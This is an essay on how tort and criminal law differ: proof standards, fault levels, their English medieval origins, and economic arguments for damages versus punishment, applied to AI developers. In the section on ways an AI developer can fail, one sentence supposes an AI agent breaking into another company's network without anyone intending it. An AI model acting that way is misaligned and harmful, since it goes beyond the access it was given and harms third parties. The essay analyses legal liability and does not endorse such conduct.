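# Damages or prosecution: what the common-law division between civil wrongs and crimes suggests for AI developers

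## What separates a civil wrong from a crime?

Legal systems descended from English law, including those of the United States and Australia, have separate civil and criminal responses to harmful conduct. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue. The court can order the wrongdoer to pay damages, a sum that normally matches the loss. A crime is conduct that the state forbids and can prosecute and punish. Many acts are both torts and crimes. A driver who knocks down a pedestrian may have to pay the hospital bills after one trial and go to prison after another, and a driver acquitted in the criminal trial can still lose the civil one.

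Companies that train AI models can also cause harm that could lead to a civil suit or a prosecution, and the choice matters because the two systems differ in much more than the penalty. The legal scholar Kenneth Simons lists nine differences in *The Crime/Tort Distinction* (2008), which focuses mainly on American law. Three concern how a case runs and where its rules come from, two concern the victim, and four concern the defendant's fault.

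### Who brings the case, and what the court can order

A tort claim belongs to the person harmed, who decides whether to sue and may settle or give up at any point. Some theorists treat this freedom as the defining feature of tort law. Simons is less sure, because a person suing over a broken contract has the same freedom. A prosecution belongs to the state, and the victim cannot compel or veto one. In England the police and the Crown Prosecution Service start most cases, and according to the British government's *A guide to criminal court statistics* no minister or judge can direct them to bring or drop one.

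A claimant in an ordinary negligence case has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused the harm. A prosecutor has to prove that the defendant did what the law forbids and, for most serious offences, did it with a guilty state of mind (mens rea), such as intention or recklessness.

A civil court mostly awards money. It can sometimes order a defendant to stop doing something, and in a few cases it adds punitive damages, a sum above the loss meant to punish and deter. A criminal court can fine, imprison or, in some American states, impose death. Because much more is at stake, criminal defendants have protections that tort defendants lack. Besides the higher standard of proof, Simons mentions the rule that sometimes keeps improperly obtained evidence out of the trial, and the double-jeopardy rule, which stops the same jurisdiction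 from convicting someone twice for the same conduct.

A conviction also carries a public condemnation that a civil judgment may lack. A defendant found liable in tort owes money, but may have done nothing that anyone would want to forbid. A quarrying firm that blasts rock with every possible precaution may still have to pay for a neighbour's cracked wall, even if everyone is content for the blasting to continue. Simons, borrowing from the economist Robert Cooter, says that criminal law always imposes sanctions, while tort law sometimes only sets a price.

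Judges still make most tort law, whereas legislatures write nearly all criminal law. One exception is the definition of murder in England, which still comes from judges. Criminal statutes tend to describe the forbidden conduct in some detail, but Simons calls the standards of tort law, especially negligence, "maddeningly vague". This vagueness lets a court apply the idea of reasonable care to a technology that no legislator had heard of, while a prosecutor has to find an existing offence that fits.

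### The two standards of proof

In a civil case, the party with the burden of proof must establish the facts on the balance of probabilities, which American lawyers call a preponderance of the evidence. The usual English wording comes from *Miller v Minister of Pensions* (1947), where Lord Denning held that the party succeeds if the tribunal thinks its case "more probable than not" and fails if the probabilities are equal. Denning called this well settled, but *Standards of Proof in Civil Litigation* notes that the earlier law seems to have been unclear.

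For some decades English judges suggested that a grave allegation needed a "heightened" civil standard of proof. The House of Lords ended that in *In re B (Children)* (2008), a child-protection case, which held that there is one civil standard, however serious the allegation or the consequences. A serious allegation is not always an unlikely one, but when an event is improbable, ordinary reasoning calls for better evidence. Lord Hoffmann had explained in an earlier case that it takes better evidence to show that an animal in Regent's Park was a lioness than to show that it was an Alsatian.

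*Jones v Birmingham City Council and another* (2023) tested this point in the UK Supreme Court. The council had won an injunction that kept a man out of much of central Birmingham, after a judge found it more likely than not that he had taken part in gang-related drug dealing. He argued that because drug dealing is a crime, his right to a fair hearing required the criminal standard. All seven justices disagreed. The proceedings were civil, Parliament had chosen the civil standard, and the court repeated that there is no heightened version of that standard. *R (on the application of Maughan) v HM Senior Coroner for Oxfordshire*, a case comment by the lawyer Jessica Jones (2020), describes a similar ruling on inquests, in which the same court held by three votes to two that the civil standard suffices for a conclusion of suicide or even unlawful killing. So the standard depends on the kind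 of proceeding, and a civil court can find that someone committed a criminal act without being sure of it.

The US Supreme Court confirmed in *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), a dispute about overtime pay, that preponderance of the evidence is also the default standard in American civil litigation, because it lets the two sides share the risk of a mistaken result roughly equally. American courts use an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing evidence", when a statute or the Constitution requires it, and in a few unusual cases, such as when the government tries to take away someone's citizenship. They apply the ordinary standard to securities fraud, even though the accusation is serious.

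In a criminal case the prosecution must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. The leading American decision is *In re Winship* (1970), which concerned a twelve-year-old boy whom New York accused of stealing $112 from a woman's purse. State law allowed the judge to find against him on a preponderance of the evidence. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution's guarantee of due process requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt of every fact that makes up the crime.

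English judges now tell juries that they must be "sure" of guilt. The formula goes back to a case of around 1950, and Zander (2026), in *Reasonable doubt?*, observes that it has hardly changed since. Official guidance came to prefer it because juries had trouble with "reasonable doubt", but McKeown (2022), in *The Crown Court Compendium and the criminal standard of proof*, argues that it merely replaces one puzzle with another. He cites an older study by Zander which asked members of the public how probable guilt would have to be before they felt sure. Three quarters wanted at least 90%, while 5% would have accepted less than 70%. These people were not sitting through a real trial, so the figures are only a rough guide. McKeown, Keane and Stares (2026), in *Are you sure?*, draw on a newer survey to report a serious risk that jurors take "sure" to mean absolutely certain, which is more than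 the law requires. Courts discourage putting any percentage on the standard, but most people in Zander's study put it far above the civil threshold of just over one half.

### Harm and the victim

Tort law normally provides a remedy only when someone has suffered harm, but criminal law has no such general requirement. Legislatures also criminalize dangerous acts that have not yet hurt anyone, acts that mainly hurt the person who does them, and some acts only because the community considers them immoral.

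Simons gives the example of a driver who takes a blind curve too fast. If he hits an oncoming car, he pays substantial damages. If the road is empty, he pays nothing, although he drove the same way. A prosecutor might charge him in both cases, but the penalty would ordinarily be much smaller if no harm occurred. Philosophers call this "moral luck", and Simons regards the question of whether chance should affect punishment at all as notoriously difficult.

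Tort law requires a loss because a claim for compensation needs something to compensate. It is harder to explain why the state may punish when there is no loss. Newhouse (2024), in *Two Types of Legal Wrongdoing*, finds an answer in Immanuel Kant's philosophy of law, reading his basic principle of right as containing one standard for civil wrongs and another for crimes. On this reading, an attempted crime is itself a crime, even if it violates no individual's rights. Newhouse also treats reckless endangerment as criminal and leaves ordinary negligence to the civil courts.

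Tort law has exceptions. Some courts compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery after a late diagnosis, and a court can order a neighbour to stop a nuisance before it gets worse. But a company that takes a terrible risk and causes no harm generally owes no damages. This matters a great deal for AI because some of the risks that worry people most have not yet materialised.

The victim's own behaviour also counts for more in tort. A pedestrian who steps into the road without looking and is hit by a car will often recover less money, but that carelessness is no defence for the driver to a criminal charge. Consent often defeats a tort claim, but in criminal law it generally does not excuse causing serious injury, and some crimes, such as selling drugs, have two willing parties.

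### The ladder of fault

Lawyers rank fault by how far the defendant fell short of the required standard and by the defendant's state of mind. The table illustrates each level with a road accident.

| Level | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict liability | Liability that does not depend on proof of fault | A new car's brakes fail because of a manufacturing flaw that no care could have prevented, and the manufacturer pays |
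| Negligence | Failure to take the care a reasonable person or firm would have taken | A driver glances away from the road for a moment |
| Gross negligence | A failure so far below reasonable care that it may deserve punishment | A driver sets off at night and never notices that the headlights are off |
| Recklessness | Being aware of an unjustified risk and taking it anyway | A driver overtakes on a blind bend, aware that someone may be coming |
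| Knowledge | Being practically certain that the harm will follow | A driver escapes the police by going straight through a crowd |
| Intention | Aiming to cause the harm | A driver runs down an enemy |

The boundaries between civil wrongs and crimes are not always neat. Simons's *Dimensions of Negligence in Criminal and Tort Law* distinguishes two meanings of "negligence": behaving in an unreasonably risky way, which is the main idea in tort, and unreasonably failing to notice a risk, which matters more in criminal law. Gross negligence is even harder to define. In *R v Adomako* (1994), an anaesthetist failed to notice that a patient's breathing tube had come loose. The House of Lords left the jury to decide whether the failure was bad enough to be criminal, and admitted that this test was somewhat circular.

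Recklessness differs from both because it depends on what the person actually realised. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix* on recklessness sets out the Australian federal definition: the person is aware of a substantial risk, and taking it is unjustifiable in the circumstances known to that person. Proof of knowledge or intention also satisfies this definition, but proof of recklessness does not establish knowledge or intention. Crimeline's *Atta-Dankwa*, a note on a 2018 English appeal, shows how easily the levels get mixed up. The prosecution alleged that a woman had driven her car at another woman. The jury asked about a charge that required intention to cause serious harm. In what the appeal court called a "collective muddle", the judge answered with the definition of recklessness, which belonged to a different charge.

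Criminal law uses the full range of fault levels, and the level often decides which offence the defendant has committed, most clearly in homicide. Tort law mostly requires negligence, though a few torts require intention and some areas impose strict liability, such as manufacturing defects, abnormally dangerous activities and an employer's liability for its employees. The minimum level of fault is usually higher in criminal law. Simons puts it at something like gross negligence or recklessness, against ordinary negligence in tort, but calls this "a very crude generalization". One exception is that a thief gets no benefit from a reasonable mistake about the value of the goods.

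Fault also matters more to a criminal sentence than to an award of damages. Criminal courts should in principle fit the punishment to the defendant's culpability and the seriousness of the harm done or threatened, while compensatory damages depend only on the harm. Simons imagines three defendants who cause identical injuries. One is strictly liable for an unavoidable flaw in a car, another took his eyes off the road for a moment, and the third overtook dangerously on a busy highway. All three pay the same compensatory damages. Punitive damages can distinguish between them to some extent, but courts rarely award them, and the amounts track culpability less closely than criminal sentences do.

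Criminal law is also more likely to excuse people completely. Insanity and early childhood can rule out criminal responsibility, while a person with a severe mental illness, and even a fairly young child, may still be liable in tort. The insanity defence very rarely succeeds, however.

### One killing, two verdicts

The best-known example of one act going through both systems is the case of O. J. Simpson, the former American football player. In June 1994 someone stabbed Simpson's former wife, Nicole Brown Simpson, and her friend Ronald Goldman to death in Los Angeles. The state prosecuted Simpson for murder, but a jury acquitted him in October 1995, so he served no sentence for the killings. The victims' families had already sued him for damages, and their claims came to trial a year after the acquittal. In February 1997 a civil jury found Simpson liable for the deaths and awarded Goldman's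 parents $8.5 million in compensation and the two estates $25 million in punitive damages.

The verdicts are consistent because the two trials had different standards of proof. A juror who thought it 75% likely that Simpson was the killer should have voted to acquit at the first trial and to hold him liable at the second. The jurors and the evidence also differed. The second jury saw photographs, unavailable at the first trial, of Simpson wearing the rare kind of shoe that had left bloody prints at the scene. It also heard Simpson testify. He had used his right not to testify at the murder trial, but once the acquittal had removed the danger of another murder prosecution, the families' lawyers could make him answer questions.

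### Four ways an AI developer can fail

Stabbing two people was clearly both a tort and a crime, and the only dispute was about who did it. With AI developers, the harder question is often what kind of wrong, if any, has occurred. A developer here is the company that trains a model, not the deployer that builds it into a service or the user who prompts it.

A developer's product may be defective, as when a model recommends a dangerous dose of medicine and a patient takes it. The patient is clearly harmed, but the developer may have been careful. A user may also commit a crime with the model, for instance by having it write the messages for a fraud. The user, not the developer, then has the guilty mind. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own with software tools, may do something no human intended that would be a crime for a person, such as breaking into another company's network.

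Finally, a developer may deliberately break its own safety framework, the written rules for testing its models and limiting severe risks, or file a false report about them. If no one is injured, there is usually nobody who can sue for damages.

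## How did English law come to have both?

By the middle of the thirteenth century, English courts had separate procedures for punishing a wrongdoer and for compensating the victim. A victim could often use either one for the same injury. Nobody yet thought of criminal law and tort law as two subjects, and lawyers only began to explain the procedures as responses to different kinds of wrong several hundred years later.

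### Three ways to pursue one robbery

Suppose that in 1250 Hugh stops a carter called Adam on the road, beats him with a staff and rides off on Adam's horse. Adam could accuse Hugh in person and demand his punishment, or he could sue for money. The king's justices could also try Hugh, whether or not Adam wanted them to.

Lawyers called the personal accusation an appeal of felony. An "appeal" here was a private prosecution, not a request for a higher court to review a decision, and a felony was a serious crime such as homicide, rape or robbery. Adam would raise the alarm, show his wounds, and accuse Hugh at the county court, which in most counties met every month. He normally had to find people to guarantee that he would see the case through, although a poor accuser only had to swear to it. If Hugh repeatedly failed to appear, the court declared him an outlaw. If he came, the case had to wait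 for the king's travelling justices, whose visits could be years apart. Hugh could then fight Adam in a judicial duel or leave the decision to a jury. A convicted robber faced death, and the king took his goods. *The Origins of the Action of Trespass* (Woodbine, 1924) describes a 1221 duel over a wounding, after which the loser was blinded and castrated as punishment.

Adam would get no damages this way. Woodbine read several thousand cases, starting from 1194, without finding one in which an accuser recovered damages through an appeal. At most, the accuser got stolen property back. In 1201, a woman whose cloak had been pawned for two gallons of wine won threepence, the price of redeeming it.

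To get money from Hugh, Adam needed a writ of trespass, a royal order that began a civil case. Once Adam had given security that he would pursue his claim, the sheriff had to make Hugh find people to guarantee that he would appear before the royal judges at Westminster. *Tort and Contract*, an Ames Foundation lecture outline on English legal history, includes the form of writ for an assault. Hugh had to explain why he had beaten and wounded Adam "with force and arms" and "against our peace", meaning the king's. If Adam won, he received damages, and Hugh also owed the king a fine for breaking the peace.

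The reference to the king's peace justified bringing the case in a royal court, and claimants soon used the whole formula whether or not it fitted the facts. In a case of 1317, the defendants had drawn wine from a cask and topped it up with salt water, and the claimant alleged that they had done so with swords, bows and arrows. By the 1370s the judges would hear some claims without these words, including one against a horse doctor whose negligent treatment had killed the horse. Much of modern tort law, including negligence, descends from these later claims, which lawyers called actions on the case.

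The remaining procedure, indictment, did not depend on Adam. In 1166 Henry II's Assize of Clarendon required local juries to report people they suspected of serious crimes. *Angevin Reform of the Appeal of Felony* (Kerr, 1995) examines the wider effort, of which the assize was part, to centralize royal justice and tighten the king's control over criminal cases. If the jurors of Adam's district reported the robbery, Hugh stood trial in the king's name. The trial jurors relied mostly on what they already knew. If Adam had begun an appeal and then dropped it, the justices could take over the case.

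| Procedure | Who started it | What could follow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appeal of felony | Adam, or a relative if Hugh had killed him | Death or mutilation for Hugh, and perhaps the return of the horse |
| Writ of trespass | Adam | Damages for Adam and a fine for the king |
| Indictment | A local jury, on behalf of the Crown | Death for Hugh and the loss of his goods to the king |

### What medieval lawyers were separating

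The historian David Seipp argues that lawyers in the royal courts already distinguished between what we now call crime and tort. On his account, they classified a case by whether winning it led mainly to punishment of the offender or compensation of the victim. They therefore grouped the appeal of felony with the indictment, even though a private person brought the appeal, and treated the writ of trespass separately. They did not classify cases by who controlled them, although modern writers often treat that as the mark of a crime.

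The words "civil" and "criminal" came from Roman law, largely through the lawyers of the Church. *Mapping Criminal Law* (Lieberman, 2002) summarises Seipp's political explanation for their success in England. In the twelfth century the king and the Church fought over who could try the clergy. Under a rough compromise, royal courts heard civil suits against clergymen and church courts heard criminal accusations against them. This gave royal lawyers a reason to classify as many cases as possible as civil. If Hugh had been a priest, Adam's suit for damages could have stayed at Westminster, while a criminal charge would have entitled Hugh to go before a church court.

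Donahue (2003), in *The Emergence of the Crime-Tort Distinction in England*, puts more weight on a change in the courts. In the fourteenth century the Crown let justices of the peace, who were local magistrates, try lesser crimes but not hear civil actions of trespass. A brawl that fell short of a felony was still called a trespass whether a jury reported it or the injured man sued, but the two kinds of case now went before different judges. Donahue thinks this split was probably quite important, and that the Roman terms made the resulting division look natural and inevitable. His account fits with Seipp's, because lawyers could have recognised two purposes long before each had its own institutions.

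Henry Maine, the Victorian legal historian, went back further and concluded in *Ancient Law* (1861) that tort came first. He wrote that the penal law of ancient communities was a law of wrongs against individuals. Anglo-Saxon law put a price on the life of every free man, according to his rank, and on every wound he might suffer. Early Roman law mostly treated theft as a matter between the thief and the owner. States punished people who endangered the whole community, but at first they passed a special law against each offender. Maine thought that even the sum a court kept for itself paid for its time and trouble and was unrelated to any injury to the public.

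The evidence supports Maine's account of who received the money better than his account of where modern tort law came from. Woodbine points out that the Anglo-Saxon payments were penalties fixed in advance, not damages that a court measured by the loss. They also disappeared early. Woodbine finds no action for damages as such in early English law, and thinks nobody needed one because people habitually settled their disputes.

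### Accusing someone in order to be paid

An appeal could not win victims damages, but the habit of settling explains why they still went to the trouble and danger of bringing one. In 1208 John Chamberlain accused Herbert of Pattesley of killing his brother. With the king's permission, they agreed that Herbert would go to the Holy Land for seven years. Thomas of Ingoldsthorpe promised to pay the dead man's family forty marks and arrange for one of them to become a monk or a canon. He also paid the king forty marks for the permission. Woodbine, who prints the agreement, suspects that people often brought appeals for wounding and other lesser injuries just so that they could reach a compromise.

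Klerman (2001), in *Settlement and the Decline of Private Prosecution in Thirteenth-Century England*, tested the connection on 1,249 appeals. Accusers withdrew or failed to pursue 677 of them. The court records seldom give the reason. Only 308 cases have records that show whether the parties settled, and in 207 of those they did. At least 17% of the appeals were therefore settled, or about 36% if two thirds of the abandoned cases ended in a settlement.

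The rate of private prosecution halved between 1200 and the 1220s, returned to its old level by the mid-1240s, and then fell by two thirds and stayed low. Klerman attributes most of this to changes in how judges treated cases that had been settled. A defendant would pay his accuser to settle only if that protected him from conviction. At the start of the century it nearly always did, because judges released defendants whose accusers no longer wanted to proceed. At other times judges sent these defendants to a jury anyway, and they could still be hanged. Defendants then had little reason to settle, so victims had less reason to prosecute.

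The recovery in the middle of the period is the best evidence for this explanation, because the Crown's growing power could explain a long decline but hardly a recovery. The last fall is harder to interpret, because it came just as the writ of trespass was giving victims a direct way to claim money.

David Friedman, an economist who writes about legal systems, replied to Seipp in *Beyond the Tort/Crime Distinction* (1996). He was interested in how closely medieval law enforcement resembled that of the eighteenth century, in function more than in form. By the eighteenth century, the appeal had almost vanished and nearly all prosecutions were indictments in the Crown's name, but private people still started them and paid most of the costs. According to Lieberman, many indictments for assault or riot ended with the defendant paying the prosecutor, and the historian Norma Landau calls such cases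 civil suits in essence. Friedman's later essay *Why Is Criminal Law?* describes someone who uses the threat of punishment for swindling to extract a payment, after which the magistrate agrees to drop the case. He calls this "the substance of tort law in the form of criminal law".

Friedman's comparison shows that a procedure's name is a poor guide to how it was used. It is weaker evidence against Seipp's thesis, since the threat of an indictment was worth money only because the procedure could end in punishment. The comparison also works best for minor offences, because taking money to drop the prosecution of a felony was itself a crime.

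State control of prosecution is quite recent. The police took over most prosecutions from victims during the nineteenth century, and Parliament legislated for a Director of Public Prosecutions in 1879 and for the Crown Prosecution Service in 1985.

### Why the victim had to wait

When the Crown relied on victims to prosecute, it risked that they would sue for damages instead. An old rule that a trespass "merged" in a felony dealt with this risk. At first, the rule meant that a victim of a serious crime could not sue for damages at all. *The Timing of Tortious and Criminal Actions for the Same Wrong* (Dyson, 2012) traces the rule and its successors over about 400 years.

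The rule that a felony "drowns" the private wrong is usually traced to *Higgins v Butcher* (1607), in which a husband sued over a beating that had killed his wife. The court rejected his claim because her death had turned the beating into a felony against the Crown. Before this, the two kinds of action seem to have been independent. The rule also had a practical side, because a felon forfeited his property to the Crown, which left little for the victim to collect.

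In *Markham v Cobb* (1625), the judges disagreed about whether a victim could bring trespass against someone whom a jury had already convicted of felony. One of them accepted that the victim could choose between trespass and an appeal, but held that after the conviction he could not contradict the jury by calling the offence a mere trespass. The law report ends with advice to consider the point well, because it mattered greatly to both sides.

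Later courts instead required the victim to prosecute before suing. In 1652 they allowed a suit against a convicted felon who had kept his property through benefit of clergy, a privilege once limited to churchmen that by then spared many other offenders from execution. In *Crosby v Leng* (1810) they held that a victim could also sue after an acquittal.

This rule was hard to enforce, because a defendant could hardly defeat a civil claim by relying on his own felony. The rule did not cover misdemeanours (lesser crimes) or stop the victim suing someone else who now had the stolen goods. In 1843 one judge doubted that victims had any special duty to prosecute, and said that Christians ought to forgive their enemies. The Court of Appeal nevertheless applied the rule in *Smith v Selwyn* (1914), halting a married couple's claim for damages until there had been a prosecution. The rule lost its basis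 when Parliament abolished the category of felony in 1967, although judges can still pause a civil case while a criminal one is under way.

The merger rule is the clearest example of English law putting the state ahead of the victim. In its later form, it required only that the prosecution come before the victim's civil claim, which gave victims who wanted compensation a reason to prosecute. Waiting could still leave them with nothing to recover, because until Parliament ended forfeiture for felony in 1870, the Crown might already have taken all the felon's property. Once the police were bringing most prosecutions, there was little reason to delay a victim's claim as a way of encouraging prosecution.

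### Blackstone's two kinds of wrong

William Blackstone gave the division its most influential explanation in his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765–69), based on his Oxford lectures. The third volume covers private wrongs, which infringe the rights of individuals "considered merely as individuals". The fourth covers public wrongs, or crimes, which violate duties owed to the whole community. In his account, damages can make up for a private wrong, but the community needs punishment to prevent crimes.

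Earlier lawyers had classified procedures. According to Lieberman, Blackstone's innovation was to try to classify the wrongs themselves, so that the nature of the wrong would determine the procedure.

Hugh's robbery shows the difficulty, because it injures Adam and also makes the roads less safe for everybody. Blackstone conceded that "every public offense is also a private wrong, and somewhat more", and that in such cases punishment displaced the private claim. He then had to explain the "somewhat more". He justified treating libel as a crime as well as a civil injury on the ground that an insulted person may resort to violence. Lieberman objects that almost any private injury could provoke violence. Blackstone's theory explains why a community might want to punish someone who has injured an individual, but it does not show which injuries deserve punishment.

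The appeal of felony did not fit this scheme well, since it let a private person demand punishment for a private injury. Blackstone discussed it briefly and stressed how rare it had become. In 1817 a jury acquitted Abraham Thornton of murdering a young woman, Mary Ashford. Her brother William could still bring an appeal of murder, and he did. Thornton answered by throwing down a gauntlet in court and claiming his right to trial by battle. In *Ashford v Thornton* (1818) the judges held that the right still existed. William Ashford would not fight, and Thornton went free. In response, Parliament abolished both the appeal and trial by battle in 1819. Bereaved families could no longer seek punishment in their own name, and until 1846 they had no general right to damages for a death either.

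### Where reasonable doubt came from

The two systems also acquired different standards of proof, but much later than their separate procedures. The phrase "reasonable doubt" appears in the trials that followed the Boston Massacre of 1770, when British soldiers fired on a crowd. Historians disagree about why it became common in English criminal courts over the following decades.

John Langbein's *The Origins of Adversary Criminal Trial* (2003) connects the criminal standard of proof with the arrival of lawyers. In the early eighteenth century an ordinary felony trial was short, and defendants had to answer the accusations themselves. The government was paying large rewards for the conviction of robbers, and prosecutors obtained evidence from accomplices who hoped to save their own lives. Both practices encouraged perjury. From the 1730s judges increasingly allowed defence lawyers to cross-examine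 witnesses. The defendant could then say little and let a lawyer attack the prosecution's case. A trial of that kind needed a rule about how strong the prosecution's case had to be.

James Whitman, in *The Origins of Reasonable Doubt* (2008), finds an older source for the reasonable-doubt rule in Christian moral theology. Someone who condemned an innocent person to death risked damnation, and a judge who felt doubt was supposed to take the safer path and refuse to convict. Fear of damnation made some jurors reluctant to convict anyone. On Whitman's reading, the instruction that only a *reasonable* doubt mattered, which now protects the accused, was originally meant to reassure these jurors.

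Whitman better explains why the rule is framed in terms of doubt, and Langbein better explains why judges started to state it when they did. Both describe trials that could end in a hanging. A civil jury awarding the price of a horse had less to fear for its conscience, and its verdict did not threaten the defendant's life.

The burden of proof remained uncertain for longer. In *Woolmington v DPP* (1935), Woolmington, a young farm worker, had shot his wife, who had left him. He said he had meant only to frighten her by threatening suicide, and that the gun had gone off by accident. The trial judge told the jury that once the prosecution had proved the killing, Woolmington had to show that it was not murder. The House of Lords quashed the conviction. Viscount Sankey called the prosecution's duty to prove guilt the "golden thread" of English criminal law, and held that a jury must acquit if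 it has a reasonable doubt about whether the killing was intentional. He made exceptions for the insanity defence and for any statute that places the burden on the defendant.

### Crimes without a guilty mind

While the courts were making serious crimes harder to prove, Parliament was creating many minor ones that were easier to prove. Industrial towns had dirty rivers, dangerous factories and adulterated food. A customer who lost very little from bad food, or never found out about it, had no reason to sue. Prosecutors could rarely show what a business owner had known. Victorian statutes therefore often prohibited a result without mentioning any state of mind, and judges had to decide whether a conviction required one.

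Nineteenth-century courts often held that a defendant could be punished without having known of the wrongdoing. In *R v Woodrow* (1846), a tobacco dealer was liable to a penalty for possessing adulterated tobacco, although he had not known that it was adulterated. In *R v Stephens* (1866), workmen at a slate quarry had tipped rubbish into a river and obstructed it. The elderly owner no longer supervised the quarry and did not know what they were doing, but the court upheld his conviction for public nuisance. The court reasoned that the case was criminal in form but civil in substance, because its real aim was to stop the nuisance. The owner could therefore be held responsible for his workers' acts, as he would have been in a civil court.

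The courts' decisions were not consistent. In *Cundy v Le Cocq* (1884), the court upheld the conviction of a publican who had sold drink to a customer without noticing that the customer was drunk. In *Sherras v De Rutzen* (1895), the court quashed the conviction of a publican who had served an on-duty policeman, who had taken off the armband that would have shown he was on duty. Mr Justice Wright started from a presumption that every offence requires mens rea, but listed exceptions, including acts that are "not criminal in any real sense" but that Parliament prohibits in the public interest, and prosecutions that are really a quick way of enforcing a civil right.

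The exceptions spread during the twentieth century, until the House of Lords restored the presumption in *Sweet v Parsley* (1970). Stephanie Sweet, a teacher, let rooms in a farmhouse to tenants who, without her knowledge, smoked cannabis there. Magistrates convicted her of being concerned in the management of premises used for smoking cannabis. The Lords quashed the conviction, holding that when a statute does not mention a guilty mind, courts must presume that Parliament did not mean to make criminals of people who were not blameworthy. Lord Reid distinguished offences that carry real disgrace from regulatory offences, for which strict liability could remain.

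Over these seven centuries, lawyers distinguished civil from criminal cases mainly by the purpose of the proceedings and the procedure for bringing them. The type of act also mattered, since nobody could bring an appeal of felony over an unpaid debt, and treason was always more than a private injury. But many acts could lead to both damages and prosecution, so even if damages suit some failure by an AI developer, prosecution may also be appropriate. The history is a poor guide to when the state *should* punish, because some of the old reasons for punishing, such as the king's income from felons' goods, have disappeared.

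## Why punish at all when the wrongdoer can be made to pay?

A company that causes $50m of harm and pays $50m in damages has, in principle, put its victims back where they were. The state may still prosecute it. Some writers defend prosecution because the threat of damages sometimes cannot deter. Others think certain wrongs call for public condemnation even if the wrongdoer pays in full.

### Prices and sanctions

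Cooter (1984), in *Prices and Sanctions*, defines a price as money that people must pay for doing something permitted, and a sanction as a penalty for doing something forbidden. The two affect behaviour differently. If a factory owes $50 for each tonne of smoke, it will keep emitting as long as another tonne earns it more than $50, so even a small change in the price can change how much it emits. If it instead faces a ruinous penalty for exceeding a legal limit, it will stay below the limit, and moving the limit will affect its emissions much more than doubling the penalty.

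The better tool depends on what officials know. *The Carrot and the Stick* (1985) summarised Cooter's rule in *Regulation*, then the journal of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Officials should set a price if they can measure the harm in each case but do not know how much of the activity is best. They should use a sanction if they know how people ought to behave but cannot measure the harm. When a chatbot recommends a wrong dose of medicine, a court can add up the patient's losses but has little idea how many people should be getting medical advice from chatbots, which favours a price. A falsified safety test favours a sanction, because nobody could measure the harm it does to the public but officials know it should never happen.

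Coffee (1991) writes in *Does "Unlawful" Mean "Criminal"?* that "tort law prices, while criminal law prohibits". Tort law weighs an activity's benefit against the harm it does to other people, but criminal law mostly does not, so a fraudster's profit does not count in his favour.

The slogan fits strict liability better than the rest of tort law. Cooter classes negligence as a sanction because a company that takes just enough care owes nothing, while one that falls slightly short owes the whole loss. But negligence damages resemble a price in that they rise with the harm and do not depend on the defendant's state of mind.

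### Why a thief should pay more than the value of the goods

Some things should not be available to everyone willing to pay their value, even when that value can be measured. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, ask why a robber should not just pay for what he takes. Their answer depends on how the law protects an entitlement, such as ownership of a cabbage patch. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the cabbages must agree a price with the owner, who can refuse. Under a liability rule, a person may take them without asking and pay whatever value a court later sets.

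If thieves owed only the market value of what they took, every property rule would become a liability rule. The court might value the goods at less than the owner would have accepted, so the thief's payment would not show that they were worth more to him than to the owner. Calabresi and Melamed therefore add an "undefinable kicker" to the penalty. In *An Economic Theory of the Criminal Law*, Posner (1985) gives the example of a jewel worth $1,000 to its owner and $10,000 to a thief. Damages of $1,000 would leave the thief $9,000 ahead, and damages of $10,000 would only cancel his gain, so Posner suggests something like $11,000.

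A driver cannot find everyone she might hit and bargain with them beforehand, so the law lets her drive and makes her pay for the accidents she carelessly causes. A company whose product occasionally injures a stranger is in the same position, but a company that breaks into a rival's network could have asked permission first. That difference alone does not justify prosecution, because a civil court could order the thief to pay the $11,000.

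### How large the payment must be

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, revived the economic study of crime by treating it like pollution, as an activity that harms others. If offenders had to pay for the harm and for the cost of catching them, they would offend only when they gained more than everyone else lost. Becker preferred fines to prison wherever offenders could pay, because a fine moves money from one person to another, while prison uses guards, buildings and the prisoner's time. Most criminal law would then become a branch of tort law that he calls "social torts". An act would be criminal only if the offender could not pay for the harm.

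Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, also find that the best fine equals the harm when the state catches every offender and offenders can pay. They note that some economists doubt an offender's gain should count as a benefit to society. If it does not count, the law should aim for stronger, possibly complete, deterrence. Whether to count the gain therefore bears on whether the law should price an act or prohibit it.

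Wrongdoers often escape. Posner gives the standard correction:

damages = harm ÷ probability that the wrongdoer has to pay

Suppose a company's conduct causes $50m of harm, but victims sue successfully only one time in five. Damages of $50m would then cost the company $10m on average, so it would continue if stopping cost more than $10m. For the average payment to equal the harm, damages must be five times as large, or $250m. Punitive damages can sometimes supply the extra $200m.

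The state can also raise the chance of catching the wrongdoer. If official investigators raised it to one in two, a payment of $100m would be enough. Polinsky and Shavell think this helps explain why the state enforces some laws itself. People usually know who broke a contract with them, but they may not know who defrauded them. Private investigators aren't allowed to use force, and would struggle to earn back the cost of a fingerprint database, for example.

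### When the harm is larger than the company

Damages can deter a company only if it can pay them. As *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows, a person with $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because he cannot lose more than he has.

Suppose a developer with $2bn available to pay damages runs a 1% risk of causing $10bn of harm. A precaution costing $30m would halve that risk.

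| | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected harm to society | 1% of $10bn = $100m | 0.5% of $10bn = $50m | $50m |
| Expected payment by the developer | 1% of $2bn = $20m | 0.5% of $2bn = $10m | $10m |

The precaution costs $30m and saves society $50m, so the developer should take it. But it would save the developer only $10m, so a developer that cares only about money will skip it, even if every victim is certain to sue and win.

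A larger fine would not fix this, because the developer loses its $2bn whether it owes $10bn or $100bn. A fine that comes out of the same $2bn may also leave less for the victims. The precaution would pay for itself only if the developer had at least $6bn to lose. Uncertain enforcement makes the problem worse, because if victims win only one time in five, a company with $2bn can face the full expected cost only of harms up to $400m.

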